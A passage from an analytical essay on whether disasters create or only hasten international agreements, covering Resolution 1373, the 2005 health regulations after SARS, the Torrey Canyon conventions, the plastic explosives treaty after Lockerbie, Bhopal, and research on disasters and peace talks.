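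These comparisons have a weakness, because the texts did not reach their different stages by chance. Governments had finished the financing convention partly because it avoided the worst disputes. Those disputes were unavoidable in the general convention, which is partly why it was still unfinished. The different outcomes may therefore have depended more on how hard each subject was than on how far drafting had advanced.

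### Seventeen days to Resolution 1373

On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 by 15 votes to none. It requires every UN member to criminalise the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It also gave states 90 days to report their progress to a new Council committee.

The Council could act this quickly because states do not have to ratify its decisions. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose binding measures in response to a threat to peace if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes. The United States was a permanent member and the victim, and Russia and China had their own reasons to support action against armed groups.

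Much of the resolution's wording on money came from the financing convention. The Council had also used its powers in a similar way in 1999, when it ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, the movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan. But when it addressed terrorist financing in general that same month, in Resolution 1269, it only called on states to suppress it. The change from a request to an order resembles what happened to the nuclear guidelines of 1986, but it took 17 days instead of five months.

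Whether the attacks affected timing, content or participation depends on what counts as the agreement. If it is the set of duties on terrorist money, participation changed most. Four states had accepted these duties before the attacks, and afterwards the resolution imposed them on all 189 UN members. The duties also came earlier, by an amount that varied between states. The convention did not enter into force until April 2002, and Iran did not join for 24 years, but every member had to act against terrorist money from September 2001. If the agreement is the resolution, the attacks probably had an existence effect, meaning that without them there would have been no such resolution for at least five years, since nothing suggests that the Council was about to impose a general duty like this.

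The resolution also differed from the convention in content, adding the reporting system but leaving out the convention's definition of terrorism and its guarantee of fair treatment for people in custody. The omission helped the Council reach unanimity but allowed the old dispute to return when states carried out the resolution. According to *Negotiations on the Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism*, a briefing by the advocacy group UN Watch, Syria noted in its report to the Council that the resolution contained no definition. Syria therefore applied a 1998 Arab convention that distinguishes terrorism from legitimate struggle against foreign occupation. Lebanon did much the same, while Egypt, Kuwait and Bahrain did not mention the distinction.

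Resolution 1373 is a doubtful example of an international agreement, since only 15 governments voted on it and the others were bound because they had accepted the Charter when they joined the UN. Some international lawyers objected that the Council was meant to deal with particular crises, not to legislate for the world. But the resolution probably led more states to join the financing convention. It urged them to join, and it already required them to pass most of the necessary laws, so ratifying took little extra work.

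### SARS and the health regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) was revising its International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and contain outbreaks, when a new disease appeared. By the 1990s the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended on governments to report cases. Governments often did not report them because other countries might stop buying their exports. Outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire led WHO's members to order a revision in May 1995, but did not produce a revised text.

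For several years the work went badly. WHO first planned for countries to report groups of symptoms, such as fever with bleeding, before anyone had identified the disease, but a trial in 21 countries gave poor results. WHO then turned to a broader rule that countries report any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. It was still developing this idea when SARS, a severe respiratory infection, began to spread in southern China in November 2002.

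SARS exposed a weakness in the old rules, which gave China no legal duty to report the disease because it was not on the list. WHO learned of the outbreak partly from rumours and messages on the internet, and China gave its first official figures only in February 2003. In April, China dismissed its health minister over the handling of the outbreak. By July, SARS had infected about 8,100 people in more than 25 countries and killed 774. It also caused heavy losses in trade and tourism.

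WHO's members acted while people were still falling ill with SARS. In May 2003 they told its director-general to take account of unofficial reports, and to alert other countries when necessary after informing the government concerned. They also set up a group of governments to negotiate the new regulations, which they adopted two years later, on 23 May 2005. In the eight years before SARS, there had been no text that governments were ready to adopt. By contrast, governments took more than five years after COVID-19 appeared to adopt the Pandemic Agreement of 2025.

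SARS probably brought the regulations forward, but it is hard to say by how much. The new approach existed before the outbreak, and a dangerous strain of bird flu spread across Asia from late 2003, which would have put pressure on governments anyway. Without SARS, the regulations might have come at any time between 2005 and about 2010. WHO's planning papers from 2002 would be the best evidence. If they show that WHO was already aiming for adoption in 2005, SARS may only have prevented another delay.

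The effect of SARS on the content is clearer in some articles than in others. Under the 2005 regulations, WHO may use reports from sources other than governments. It must ask the country concerned to verify them, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, WHO may share the information with other states when the danger justifies it. These rules built on earlier practice, as WHO had been collecting unofficial reports since the late 1990s. SARS showed the harm of waiting for an official report, which made it harder for governments to defend their control over information. The outbreak is certainly the reason SARS is one of the four diseases of which countries must report even a single case.

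SARS had little effect on participation, because WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on all members except those that reject them or enter reservations within a fixed period. As with Resolution 1373, the rules did not need separate approval from nearly 200 parliaments.

A dispute over whether the regulations should mention biological weapons could also have stopped the health negotiators. They avoided it by defining disease "irrespective of origin or source", so that the same duties apply to a natural outbreak and a deliberate one. Governments could accept this wording because doctors need to contain an infection whoever started it. The negotiators of the general convention on terrorism could not use similar wording, because the convention's purpose was to decide whose violence was a crime.

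## Which disasters led to agreements that nobody had drafted?

Most of the agreements examined so far had some text in place before the disaster, such as a draft, a set of guidelines or a clause in another plan. Cases without such a text are a better test of whether disasters can create agreements. The wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 and the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, in 1988 both come close to having no earlier text, and governments adopted treaties within three years of each. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, killed far more people, but governments took more than seven years to adopt a treaty on industrial accidents.

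### The law before the *Torrey Canyon*

The *Torrey Canyon* was carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil when it ran onto a reef between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly on 18 March 1967. Oil spread to the English and French coasts. After attempts to save the ship failed, British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil.

Britain's right to bomb the ship was uncertain, because the reef lay in international waters and the ship flew the Liberian flag. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Emanuelli recounts in *The Right of Intervention of Coastal States on the High Seas* that Britain's own Chamber of Shipping called the bombing a dangerous precedent, while France complained that the bombing had sent more oil to the French coast. Britain relied on a general right of self-protection but knew that the law was ambiguous.

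Governments had adopted a treaty on oil pollution in 1954 and reviewed it in 1962, but it dealt with oil that crews discharged deliberately. The French environmental group Robin des Bois says that rule-makers overlooked wrecks despite several earlier warnings.

The law on compensation was no better prepared. Griggs, in *“Torrey Canyon”, 45 Years On*, describes the advice that his father, also a maritime lawyer, gave the London liability insurers in April 1967. Claimants had to prove negligence, and it was unclear whether the crew worked for the ship's owner or for the company that had chartered it. Hotels that lost customers but suffered no physical damage would probably get nothing. The owner was a Bermudan company that English courts could not easily reach. Britain overcame the jurisdiction problem only because one of the company's two other tankers called four months later at Singapore,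 where the British government had it seized.

A 1957 convention limited the owner's liability to about £1.5 million, or $4.2 million, unless the owner was personally at fault. Emanuelli puts the damage at $18 million. Under American law the limit was the value of what was left of the ship, arguably one lifeboat worth $50.

### Two conventions in 32 months

On 4 May 1967, less than seven weeks after the wreck, officials from 16 countries met in London for a special session of the council of IMCO, the UN shipping agency now called the IMO (Reuters, 1967). Britain had asked for the session. The council created a legal committee and asked it how far a threatened state "can, or should be enabled to" act against a ship outside its own waters. That wording suggests that governments had not yet agreed whether the right existed, let alone drafted a treaty about it. By late June, Britain had promised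 the committee a working paper, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1967).

IMCO named the ship in the title of the resolution that called the diplomatic conference, *Convening of a Conference on “Torrey Canyon” Matters* (1968). The conference met in Brussels and produced two conventions in November 1969, 32 months after the wreck.

The Intervention Convention allows a coastal state to take necessary measures on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution from a shipping accident. The state must consult the ship's flag state first, except in extreme urgency, keep its response in proportion to the danger, and pay for damage that goes beyond what was reasonably necessary. Emanuelli finds these terms very similar to the legal committee's draft. He also asks whether the convention created a right or only codified one that states already had. If Britain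 already had the right, the wreck mainly affected content, by leading governments to turn a disputed claim into a rule with conditions.

The Civil Liability Convention made a larger change. Claimants no longer had to prove negligence, and owners of large tankers had to carry insurance. Owners could normally limit their liability to $134 per ton of the ship's size, up to a maximum of $14 million. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* called this a step backward from the 1957 limit of $207 per ton, but about two-thirds of that sum was reserved for deaths and injuries. For property damage alone, the *Torrey Canyon*'s limit works out to roughly $69 per ton. The new convention about doubled that, to $8.2 million for a ship of its size. The magazine's criticism of the maximum was stronger, because liability stopped rising at about 104,000 tons and much larger tankers were on the way.

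### Would a later wreck have produced the same rules?

Griggs rejects the widespread belief that modern oil pollution law resulted directly from the *Torrey Canyon* wreck. In the mid-1960s, he writes, a series of spills near the Cape of Good Hope led to calls for a South African law requiring passing tankers to carry proof of insurance. Oil companies feared that other countries would copy it. In May 1968 he heard two senior oil company lawyers discuss a voluntary compensation scheme over breakfast in Cape Town, and it was clear to him that such discussions had begun before the wreck. Tanker owners published the scheme, known as TOVALOP, in January 1969.

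This is weak evidence that a treaty was coming anyway. Griggs was recalling a conversation from more than 40 years earlier, and it took place 14 months after the wreck. War had also closed the Suez Canal in June 1967 and sent many more tankers round the Cape, which may explain some of the urgency he heard. The companies wanted a private scheme that would make national laws unnecessary, and Griggs mentions no government that was drafting a convention. But the threat of different insurance rules in every port would have given the industry a reason to accept a single treaty. This pressure concerned only compensation, so it would not have settled when a state may bomb a foreign ship.

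The growing size of tankers is a better reason to expect that similar rules would have come without the *Torrey Canyon*. The first tanker of more than 200,000 tonnes entered service in 1966, and any of several later wrecks could have prompted the rules. The table assumes that governments would have taken 32 months to agree after a later wreck, as they did after the *Torrey Canyon*.

| Later wreck | Date | Conventions adopted | Delay compared with 1969 |
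|---|---|---|---|
| *Arrow*, Canada | February 1970 | October 1972 | 3 years |
| *Metula*, Chile | August 1974 | April 1977 | 7 years |
| *Amoco Cadiz*, France | March 1978 | November 1980 | 11 years |

When disasters of one kind recur, if one had not happened, another usually would have later. Suppose a wreck serious enough to frighten an influential government happens in one year out of four, and half of such wrecks lead to a treaty. Each year then has a 1 in 8 chance of a wreck that leads to a treaty. The chance of no such wreck is 0.875⁵, or 51%, over five years, and 0.875²⁰, or 7%, over 20. At these invented rates, the *Torrey Canyon* had about an even chance of an existence effect over five years, but very probably had only a timing effect over 20. The real chance of an existence effect over five years may be somewhat higher, because the *Arrow* spilled much less oil than the *Torrey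 Canyon* and affected only one country's coast.

### Marking explosives before Lockerbie

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Investigators found that the bomb, hidden in a radio cassette player, contained Semtex, a Czechoslovak plastic explosive. Plastic explosives are easy to mould and give off so little vapour that the detectors of the time usually missed them. Manufacturers can make them easier to detect by mixing in a small amount of a chemical that evaporates more readily.

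The idea of marking explosives was more than 20 years old when international work on it began in 1989. The National Research Council's *Improving the Capability to Detect Explosives* (1998) describes American research on such markers from 1965 until 1980, when Congress stopped the responsible agency from continuing it. Congress had been considering a proposal to require markers in commercial explosives and gunpowder, but the proposal failed. Some of the science therefore existed before 1989, although the researchers had favoured tiny capsules of a fluorine compound rather than the simpler additives that the treaty later adopted.

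On 12 December 1988, nine days before the bombing, Murphy (1988), a senior official in Dublin, asked Ireland's ambassador in Vienna to raise Semtex with the Czechoslovak government, because large quantities had reached the IRA. He wanted that government to keep explosives away from paramilitaries, but did not mention marking or a treaty. The ambassador replied on 1 March that British–Czechoslovak discussions had begun on 6 January, 16 days after the bombing (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 1989).

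One British statement could mean that the talks began before January 1989. Francis Maude, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain had been discussing Semtex with Prague "for over a year", according to Hansard. But he was answering a question about Czechoslovakia's recent political changes, which began in late November 1989. If he spoke early in 1990, his statement would be consistent with talks that began in January 1989. Britain's files on Semtex from 1988 would show whether talks had begun by then.

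Earlier bombings are also evidence that no treaty was about to appear. Tswanya (1991), in *Analysis of the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives*, reports that at the conference that adopted the treaty, Cuba's delegate recalled that plastic explosive had destroyed a Cuban airliner years before. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had only condemned it. India's delegate said that governments had taken no tangible international measures between the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight and the Lockerbie bombing. The Air India bomb killed 329 people, more than the Lockerbie bomb, so the number of deaths cannot explain the different response.

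The victims' nationalities may partly explain why Lockerbie led to an agreement. Most of those killed were American, the plane fell on Britain, and both countries were permanent members of the Security Council. Czechoslovakia's position probably mattered too. The Irish ambassador found officials in Prague worried about their country's image and judged that they wanted to distance it from the bombing. Governments that attract blame often resist new rules, but a rule for every producer would let Czechoslovakia show good faith without admitting guilt. It would also lose few sales, since officials said it had already stopped exporting Semtex, although they gave both 1976 and 1982 as the date.

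### Twenty-six months from the bombing to the treaty

In January 1989 Czechoslovakia invited Britain to join it in proposing a convention on plastic explosives at the UN, according to Hansard (1989). Czechoslovakia wanted a working group of experts and an annual register of every country's exports of the explosives. Britain preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), because it thought talks at the UN could go on indefinitely. ICAO's experts met in March 1989 and concluded that marking the explosives was technically possible. In June the Security Council called for an international system of marking, and ICAO made the treaty its legal committee's highest priority.

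Drafting started almost from nothing. The first draft, by the committee's rapporteur, borrowed heavily from treaties against hijacking and sabotage, and would have created new international crimes. Argentina and Germany favoured that approach. Britain offered a narrower text that only restricted the manufacture and movement of unmarked explosives. Tswanya, who attended the conference as an observer, describes the British text as the basis of the final convention. Governments adopted the convention by consensus on 1 March 1991.

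Piera Valdés (2025), in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, calls the treaty the fastest in ICAO's history. Two more recent aviation security negotiations took over five years and nine years. Valdés attributes the speed partly to outside political pressure on ICAO, which held more meetings on the subject in 1990 than its budget would normally have allowed.

Negotiators limited the convention to plastic explosives so that they could finish quickly. Some governments wanted to cover other explosives, but the United States, the Soviet Union, France, China and others refused. The experts had tested only plastic explosives, and these governments expected countries to ratify a limited text sooner. Brazil wanted the markers to identify the manufacturer as well, but the convention does not require this. It also contains no export register, allows armed forces up to 15 years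 to use up or destroy most old stocks, and gives ICAO no power to check compliance.

The convention still took more than seven years to enter into force, in June 1998. It had a practical effect before then, as American and Czech factories had already been marking their plastic explosives for several years. According to the National Research Council, adding one of the approved chemicals makes C-4, an American military explosive, about a million times easier to detect, and the original minimum was only 0.1% of the explosive's weight.

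The case that Lockerbie had an existence effect over a few years is therefore strong, but another bombing complicates it. In September 1989 a similar bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA Flight 772, over the Sahara and killed 170 people. If that attack had started the process instead, and the treaty had still taken 26 months, it would have come in November 1991, only nine months later than it did. France was also a permanent member of the Security Council. However, the Air India bombing had produced no treaty, so the UTA bombing might have produced none either, especially without the pressure that Lockerbie put on Czechoslovakia. The case for an existence effect is stronger for the series of attacks on airliners than for Lockerbie alone.

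### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a poisonous gas used to make pesticides leaked from a plant in Bhopal run by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Official counts of the dead later passed 5,000, and some estimates are much higher. India and the United States passed national laws in 1986, and chemical companies promoted Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that began in Canada in 1985. UNEP published guidance on local emergency planning in 1988, but none of these measures created obligations between states.

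The simplest explanation is that the gas harmed people in only one country. No neighbouring country had a damaged coast or contaminated food. The main international dispute was over compensation, and Union Carbide settled it with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. Other governments could make their own factories safer without a treaty. But harm within one country doesn't rule out an agreement. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, has written many conventions on dangers inside factories.

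Another explanation, that no organisation had the task, is only partly right because several had a share of it. The ILO dealt with workers, but most of Bhopal's victims lived near the factory rather than working in it. UNEP dealt with pollution. Since the 1970s, governments at the UN had also been negotiating a code of conduct for transnational companies, which might have covered a parent company's responsibility for a foreign subsidiary. They disagreed about what duties such companies should have, and abandoned the code in the early 1990s. As with the general convention on terrorism, a shock came while a draft was pending but did not settle the main dispute.

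The mobility of ships explains the difference more persuasively than industry's preference for voluntary codes. A tanker owner who faced different insurance laws in every port had something to gain from a single international rule. A chemical company could comply with Indian law at its factory in Bhopal and American law at its factory in West Virginia, and a treaty would mostly have added costs. The preference for voluntary codes is not enough by itself to explain the difference, because tanker owners had their own scheme in force a month before the Brussels conference opened, and governments still adopted a binding convention.

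Two later conventions dealt with industrial accidents, but how much Bhopal influenced them is debatable. In March 1992, members of the UN's regional commission for Europe, which also includes the United States and Canada, adopted a convention on accidents that affect other countries, which would not have covered Bhopal. A more likely cause is a fire at a Swiss chemical warehouse in November 1986, which poisoned the Rhine far downstream. Western Europe had also already had a law on major industrial hazards since 1982, prompted by a release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, in 1976.

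The ILO's Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents Convention, adopted in June 1993, fits Bhopal much better. It requires operators of dangerous plants to assess hazards and plan for emergencies, and a country that bans a process as too dangerous must tell countries that import the process why. The ILO's annual conference had passed a resolution on hazardous industrial processes in 1985, six months after the leak. If that resolution began the work on the convention, Bhopal put the subject on the agenda. The agreement still took another eight years, and only about 20 countries have ratified it. India did not do so until 2008, and the United States is not a party. Governments' written comments on the ILO's early drafts would show how often they gave Bhopal as a reason.

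### Are treaties without drafts always narrow?

| | *Torrey Canyon* | Lockerbie | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-border harm | Oil from a Liberian ship reached Britain and France | Czechoslovak explosive destroyed an American plane over Britain | The gas affected only India |
| Competent organisation | IMCO, which had to create a legal committee | ICAO, which already had one | The ILO, UNEP and others each had part of the task |
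| Scope of the rules needed | Oil spills from ships | One type of explosive | Many chemicals and kinds of factory |
| Cost to the main states | Insurance, paid mostly by shipowners | A cheap additive and the replacement of old stocks | Inspections, safer plants and possibly new limits on companies |
| Time to a treaty | 32 months | 26 months | Over 7 years |

All four conditions favoured agreement in the first two cases and made it harder in the third, so these cases alone cannot show which condition mattered most. A permanent organisation does not seem essential, since shipping had none in 1912 and a convention still followed the sinking of the *Titanic*. Low cost and a limited subject look more important, because negotiators who start without a draft have little time to settle large disputes before attention fades.

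The two treaties also depended on more groundwork than the lack of a draft suggests. Insurers already knew how shipowners' liability worked, and chemists had studied markers for years. Legal committees could turn a simple instruction into treaty articles within a year or so. But no government had been willing to propose new rules until Britain did so within weeks of the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, and Czechoslovakia within weeks of Lockerbie.

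Broader agreements, most obviously the UN Charter, have also followed catastrophes, but the allied governments had time to prepare the Charter during a world war that lasted six years. The clearest cases in which a sudden disaster led to an agreement that nobody had drafted are on technical subjects where the remedy was fairly obvious. Disasters can therefore create agreements, at least for several years, but these cases give little reason to expect a disaster to produce a wide or expensive treaty without an existing draft.

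Governments can expand a narrow treaty if they have an easy way to do so. In 1973 they extended the right of intervention to dangerous substances other than oil, and they have raised the compensation available for spills several times. The plastic explosives convention has changed much less. In 1991 the airlines' association asked for a way to add other explosives later, but the convention has no clause for amending its main text. By 2025 governments had changed only the technical annex, twice.

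## What do studies of disasters and peace talks show?

Few treaty subjects have more than one or two disasters to study. Researchers have far more cases when they ask whether earthquakes, floods and storms lead enemies to negotiate, and this is the only version of the question that anyone has tested statistically across many cases.

Natural disasters have an advantage as a test because the timing of an earthquake does not depend on how close diplomats are to a deal. The Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, grew out of the same rivalry as the agreements that followed it, which makes their causes hard to separate. Death tolls are less independent of politics than the timing of an earthquake, since they depend on how well governments have built and prepared. Maekawa and Gizelis, in *Trading peace for hazard management?*, prefer the term "natural hazard" because exposure to a flood or earthquake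 does not by itself produce a disaster.

### Kelman's case studies

Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher, has studied what he calls disaster diplomacy for more than 20 years and published a book of that name in 2012. According to *Acting on disaster diplomacy*, the first cases were the 1999 earthquakes in Greece and Turkey, the monitoring of hurricanes that threaten both Cuba and the United States, and efforts to prevent a drought disaster in southern Africa. Later cases include flood warning systems and vaccination campaigns that might produce ceasefires.

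The collection includes cases in which work on a disaster, before or after it, might have affected relations between parties that do not normally cooperate, so it also covers failures. Kelman and JC Gaillard wrote in The Korea Times (2012) that earthquakes in Iran could have improved its relations with the United States but never did. After the Bam earthquake of December 2003, for example, Iran accepted American relief workers but declined a visit by an American senator.

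The case studies trace relations before and after each event. On his website, Disaster Diplomacy, Kelman concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy for weeks or months if it already had some other basis. Over several years, changes of leader, distrust and old grievances matter more. Disasters also sometimes make conflicts worse.

Kelman argues that disasters catalyse diplomacy but do not create it, which is similar to the critics' argument about treaties. But he counts trade links and cultural connections, as well as secret negotiations, as an existing basis for diplomacy. Almost any two neighbours trade, so by that standard almost no diplomacy could count as new. Secret negotiations are much better evidence that talks were coming anyway. The failures in his collection show that a disaster is not enough by itself, but case studies alone cannot show how often the same contacts would have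 led to diplomacy without a disaster.

### Talks in the year before and the year after

Kreutz (2012), in *From Tremors to Talks*, studied pairs of governments and separatist groups between 1990 and 2004. He compared the 12 months before each natural disaster with the 12 months after it, looking separately at new negotiations, ceasefires and peace agreements. He expected that disasters could create ripe moments in Zartman's sense, because a government under pressure to deliver relief would have a reason to offer the separatists concessions.

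Talks and ceasefires became more likely after disasters, but the effect on peace agreements was smaller. The results were strongest in democracies and after severe disasters, where governments were under the most pressure to provide relief. That pattern supports Kreutz's explanation, though he says the overall support is only partial.

The weaker result for agreements has at least two possible explanations. Disasters may start talks without helping the parties settle anything, or agreements may be too rare for the data to reveal an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 sets of talks begin in the year before a disaster and 40 in the year after, while the parties sign two agreements in the year before and four in the year after. If disasters made no difference, each event would be equally likely to fall in either year. At least 40 of the 60 talks would then fall in the later year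 less than 1% of the time, but at least four of the six agreements would do so 34% of the time, so the same doubling would be strong evidence of an effect on talks but very weak evidence of one on agreements.

A 12-month comparison also cannot show whether disasters cause talks or only hasten them. If a flood brings forward talks that would have begun 18 months later, they appear in the year after the flood, just as new talks would. Researchers can distinguish the two by studying many conflicts, but not from a single treaty. If disasters only hasten talks, new talks should be unusually rare in the second and third years after a disaster.

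Whether a disaster hits one side or both also matters. Nemeth and Lai (2022), in *When do natural disasters lead to negotiations in a civil war?*, used more precise data on where disasters struck. They reasoned that if both sides suffer, neither should expect to win soon, but if only one side suffers, its enemy may see a chance to attack. Negotiations consistently became more likely when a disaster hit both sides, but the result for disasters that hit only one side changed with the details of the statistical model.

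The working paper *The Severity of Natural Disasters* reports that deaths slightly reduce the chance that negotiations begin until the toll becomes very high, at which point the chance rises significantly. If that is right, studies that average over all disasters could miss the effect of the worst ones.

### More talks and longer wars

Several studies find that disasters make conflicts worse. *Fuel to the Fire* (2016) argues that disasters prolong civil wars by weakening the state's ability to suppress rebels and helping the rebels avoid defeat. A University of Denver research brief (2021) re-analysed an earlier study of how long civil wars last and found that a war was less likely to end in a year with more sudden disasters. *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry* (2022) links disasters to greater hostility between rival states.

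In *Rise or Recede?* (2023), Tobias Ide, a political scientist at Murdoch University in Australia, examined armed conflicts after major climate-related disasters such as floods and storms. He found that the conflicts did not consistently escalate or ease.

| Study | Conflicts | Outcome | Result after disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutz | Governments and separatists, 1990–2004 | Talks, ceasefires and agreements | More talks and ceasefires, less effect on agreements |
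| Nemeth and Lai | Territorial civil wars, 1980–2005 | Negotiations | More likely if both sides suffered |
| *Fuel to the Fire* | 224 civil conflicts, 1946–2005 | Length of the conflict | Longer |
| *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry* | Rival states, 1900–2010 | Hostility | Higher |
| Ide | 21 armed conflicts | Intensity of fighting | Rose in 29%, fell in 33%, did not change in 38% |

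These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different outcomes. A disaster can start talks and still lengthen a war if the talks fail, or if a ceasefire gives both armies time to recover. But part of the link between disasters and long wars may not be causal. Poor countries with weak governments tend to have both more deaths from disasters and longer rebellions, and statistical controls don't fully remove these differences. Kreutz's method partly avoids this problem by comparing the same enemies before and after a disaster, but a general trend towards negotiation could still look like an effect of disasters.

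Researchers disagree more directly about whether disasters start civil wars. *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (Nel and Righarts, 2008) found that disasters significantly raised the risk between 1950 and 2000. *Don't Blame the Weather!* (Slettebak, 2012) found a lower risk in countries that had suffered climate-related disasters.

Ide attributes his mixed results to the balance of power. In *How Climate Change and Natural Disasters Provide Opportunities for Conflict Resolution*, he recounts that floods in the Indian state of Assam in 1998 impoverished many people and made them angrier at the government, which helped a separatist army recruit and increase its attacks. In Somalia a year earlier, floods cut the income of two rival factions and blocked their movements, and both fought less.

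Ide's later book covers 36 disasters of all kinds in conflict zones. Nine of them significantly reduced the fighting, usually for six to twelve months, according to his Peace News summary, *Disasters as Drivers of Peace?*. The main reason was that the disaster left the fighters less able to fight. Less often, they wanted to look good to the public. Ide contrasts these findings with earlier theories that emphasised solidarity.

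### One wave, two wars

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 struck two regions with long separatist wars, Aceh in Indonesia and the north-east of Sri Lanka. In Aceh it killed at least 165,000 people. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM), which had fought for independence since 1976, declared a ceasefire the next day and signed a peace agreement with the Indonesian government in Helsinki in August 2005. Sri Lanka's war resumed in 2006 and ended in 2009, when the army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, the separatist movement that had controlled much of the north-east.

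The critics' best evidence about Aceh is that Indonesia's newly elected government had approached GAM through Finnish mediators before the tsunami, as Himal Southasian's *Two very different processes* reports. Talks in early 2005 were therefore likely even without the disaster. An agreement was less likely, because earlier efforts had failed. The two sides signed a ceasefire in December 2002, but it collapsed after about five months and the government declared martial law.

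In February 2005, two months after the tsunami, GAM gave up its demand for independence and accepted self-government within Indonesia. The disaster may have changed its position, but so may the army's campaign, which had already driven GAM's fighters into the mountains. If GAM's leaders had privately told the mediators before 26 December that they would accept self-government, the tsunami probably only hastened the agreement, but if they had refused, the case for a larger effect would be much stronger. The mediators' notes from December 2004 would be the most useful evidence.

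The disaster may also have affected how the agreement worked. Indonesia had restricted foreigners' access to Aceh since 2003, but after the tsunami it had to let in foreign aid workers. That may have made it easier for the government to accept the monitors from the European Union and South-East Asian countries who supervised the agreement.

Without the tsunami, Indonesia and GAM would probably not have reached a peace agreement by the end of 2005. It is much less certain that they would still have had no agreement after ten years, since Indonesia had a new government that wanted to negotiate and GAM was losing ground.

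Sri Lanka had had a ceasefire since 2002 and Norwegian mediators were already involved, which made its groundwork look better, but talks had stopped in 2003. Michael Renner, a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, told a meeting at the Wilson Center that the ceasefire had come more from military stalemate and economic crisis than from real readiness to compromise.

The tsunami hurt both sides in Sri Lanka too, so shared suffering does not explain why only Aceh made peace. In Sri Lanka, relief became part of the dispute. In June 2005 the government and the Tigers agreed to distribute aid together in the north-east. Opponents saw this as recognition of a separate Tamil administration, and the Supreme Court suspended important parts of the plan within weeks. *Can Natural Disasters Precipitate Peace?* concludes from both countries that negotiators should keep relief separate from the peace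 process, and that active mediators matter.

Another comparison of the two countries, *Beyond Disaster*, argues that the tsunami and foreign pressure offered a way out where neither side saw a chance of military victory. This fits Zartman's theory, but it needs evidence from before the tsunami. Indonesian commanders had been gaining ground in Aceh, and some may have expected to win.

### Greece and Turkey in 1999

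On 17 August 1999 an earthquake near Izmit, in north-western Turkey, killed more than 17,000 people. Greece sent rescuers at once, and when a smaller earthquake struck Athens on 7 September, Turkey did the same. That December, Greece dropped its opposition to Turkey becoming a candidate for European Union membership. Journalists called the change "earthquake diplomacy".

Relations between Greece and Turkey had begun to improve before the first earthquake. They had been very bad early in 1999, after Turkish agents captured Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish rebel group PKK, who had been hiding at the Greek ambassador's residence in Kenya. The Greek foreign minister resigned over the affair. His successor, George Papandreou, worked with his Turkish counterpart, Ismail Cem, during the war in Kosovo that spring. On 30 June they agreed to open talks on trade, tourism, the environment and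 crime, and officials met in July.

The earthquakes therefore did not start the talks, but they may have made it easier for Papandreou to go beyond trade and tourism and concede something as controversial as Turkey's candidacy. *Avalanches and Olive Branches* (Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski, 2011) explains how this could happen. When people publicly express compassion for a rival country and support better relations, a leader who remains hostile risks losing their approval, which political scientists call an audience cost.

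Akcinaroglu and her co-authors tested the idea by analysing the content of texts and changes in rivalry over time, and comparing Greece and Turkey with India and Pakistan. They found that routine violence, including violence between communities, discouraged the public from supporting reconciliation and helped explain why the two rivalries developed differently. But the pairs differed in other important ways. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO, and the European Union could offer Turkey something it wanted. India and Pakistan had no comparable outside incentive to settle.

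The date of the December summit had nothing to do with the earthquakes. Greek diplomats' instructions for the summit, especially any written before August, would show whether the government was already planning to drop its veto. The larger disputes over the Aegean Sea remained unresolved, as one would expect from Kelman's conclusion about the long term.

The Izmit earthquake also shows why leaders' explanations need checking. In Peace News, Ide says that the PKK presented its ceasefire as a humanitarian gesture after the disaster, although it had stopped fighting for other reasons. Two weeks before the earthquake, Öcalan, by then in a Turkish prison, had called for an end to the fighting. A disaster can give leaders a respectable public reason for a decision they have already made, and historians who rely on their speeches will then overstate the disaster's influence.

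### From peace talks to treaties on technology

An earthquake can change public mood and put enemies in contact, but it gives them no new information about their dispute. The Izmit earthquake gave Greece and Turkey no new evidence about who owned the Aegean seabed, and no peace agreement could have prevented another earthquake. A nuclear accident, in contrast, can change what governments believe about reactors, and a treaty can address the fault it reveals. Studies of natural disasters therefore probably understate how much a technological disaster can contribute to an agreement when it exposes a danger that governments had underestimated.

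They may also overstate how readily enemies cooperate afterwards. Neither Greece nor Turkey had caused the other's earthquake. People blame governments for unsafe buildings and slow relief, as the anger in Assam shows, but they usually blame their own government, not the foreign rival it must negotiate with. The rival may, however, be responsible for an industrial accident or an attack.

The finding by Nemeth and Lai seems easier to apply, because it depends on bargaining rather than the kind of disaster. If an accident with a new technology harms two competitors, both have a reason to consider limits, but if it harms only one, the other may see an opportunity to move ahead. But the evidence comes from armies that disasters had weakened, and a frightening accident may barely affect a government's power.

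The difference between starting talks and finishing them probably matters for treaties too. If political attention fades about as fast as the lulls in fighting that Ide describes, it would last long enough to finish talks as quick as those after Chernobyl, but not the longer talks after the *Torrey Canyon* and Lockerbie.

Emergency work can also compete with making and carrying out agreements. Maekawa and Gizelis studied how well countries carried out comprehensive peace agreements between 1992 and 2015. After natural hazards, countries with UN peace operations made less progress than countries without them, apparently in part because the missions diverted staff and money to relief. The few officials who understand a dangerous technology could face a similar conflict if they have to both contain an accident and negotiate rules to prevent the next one.

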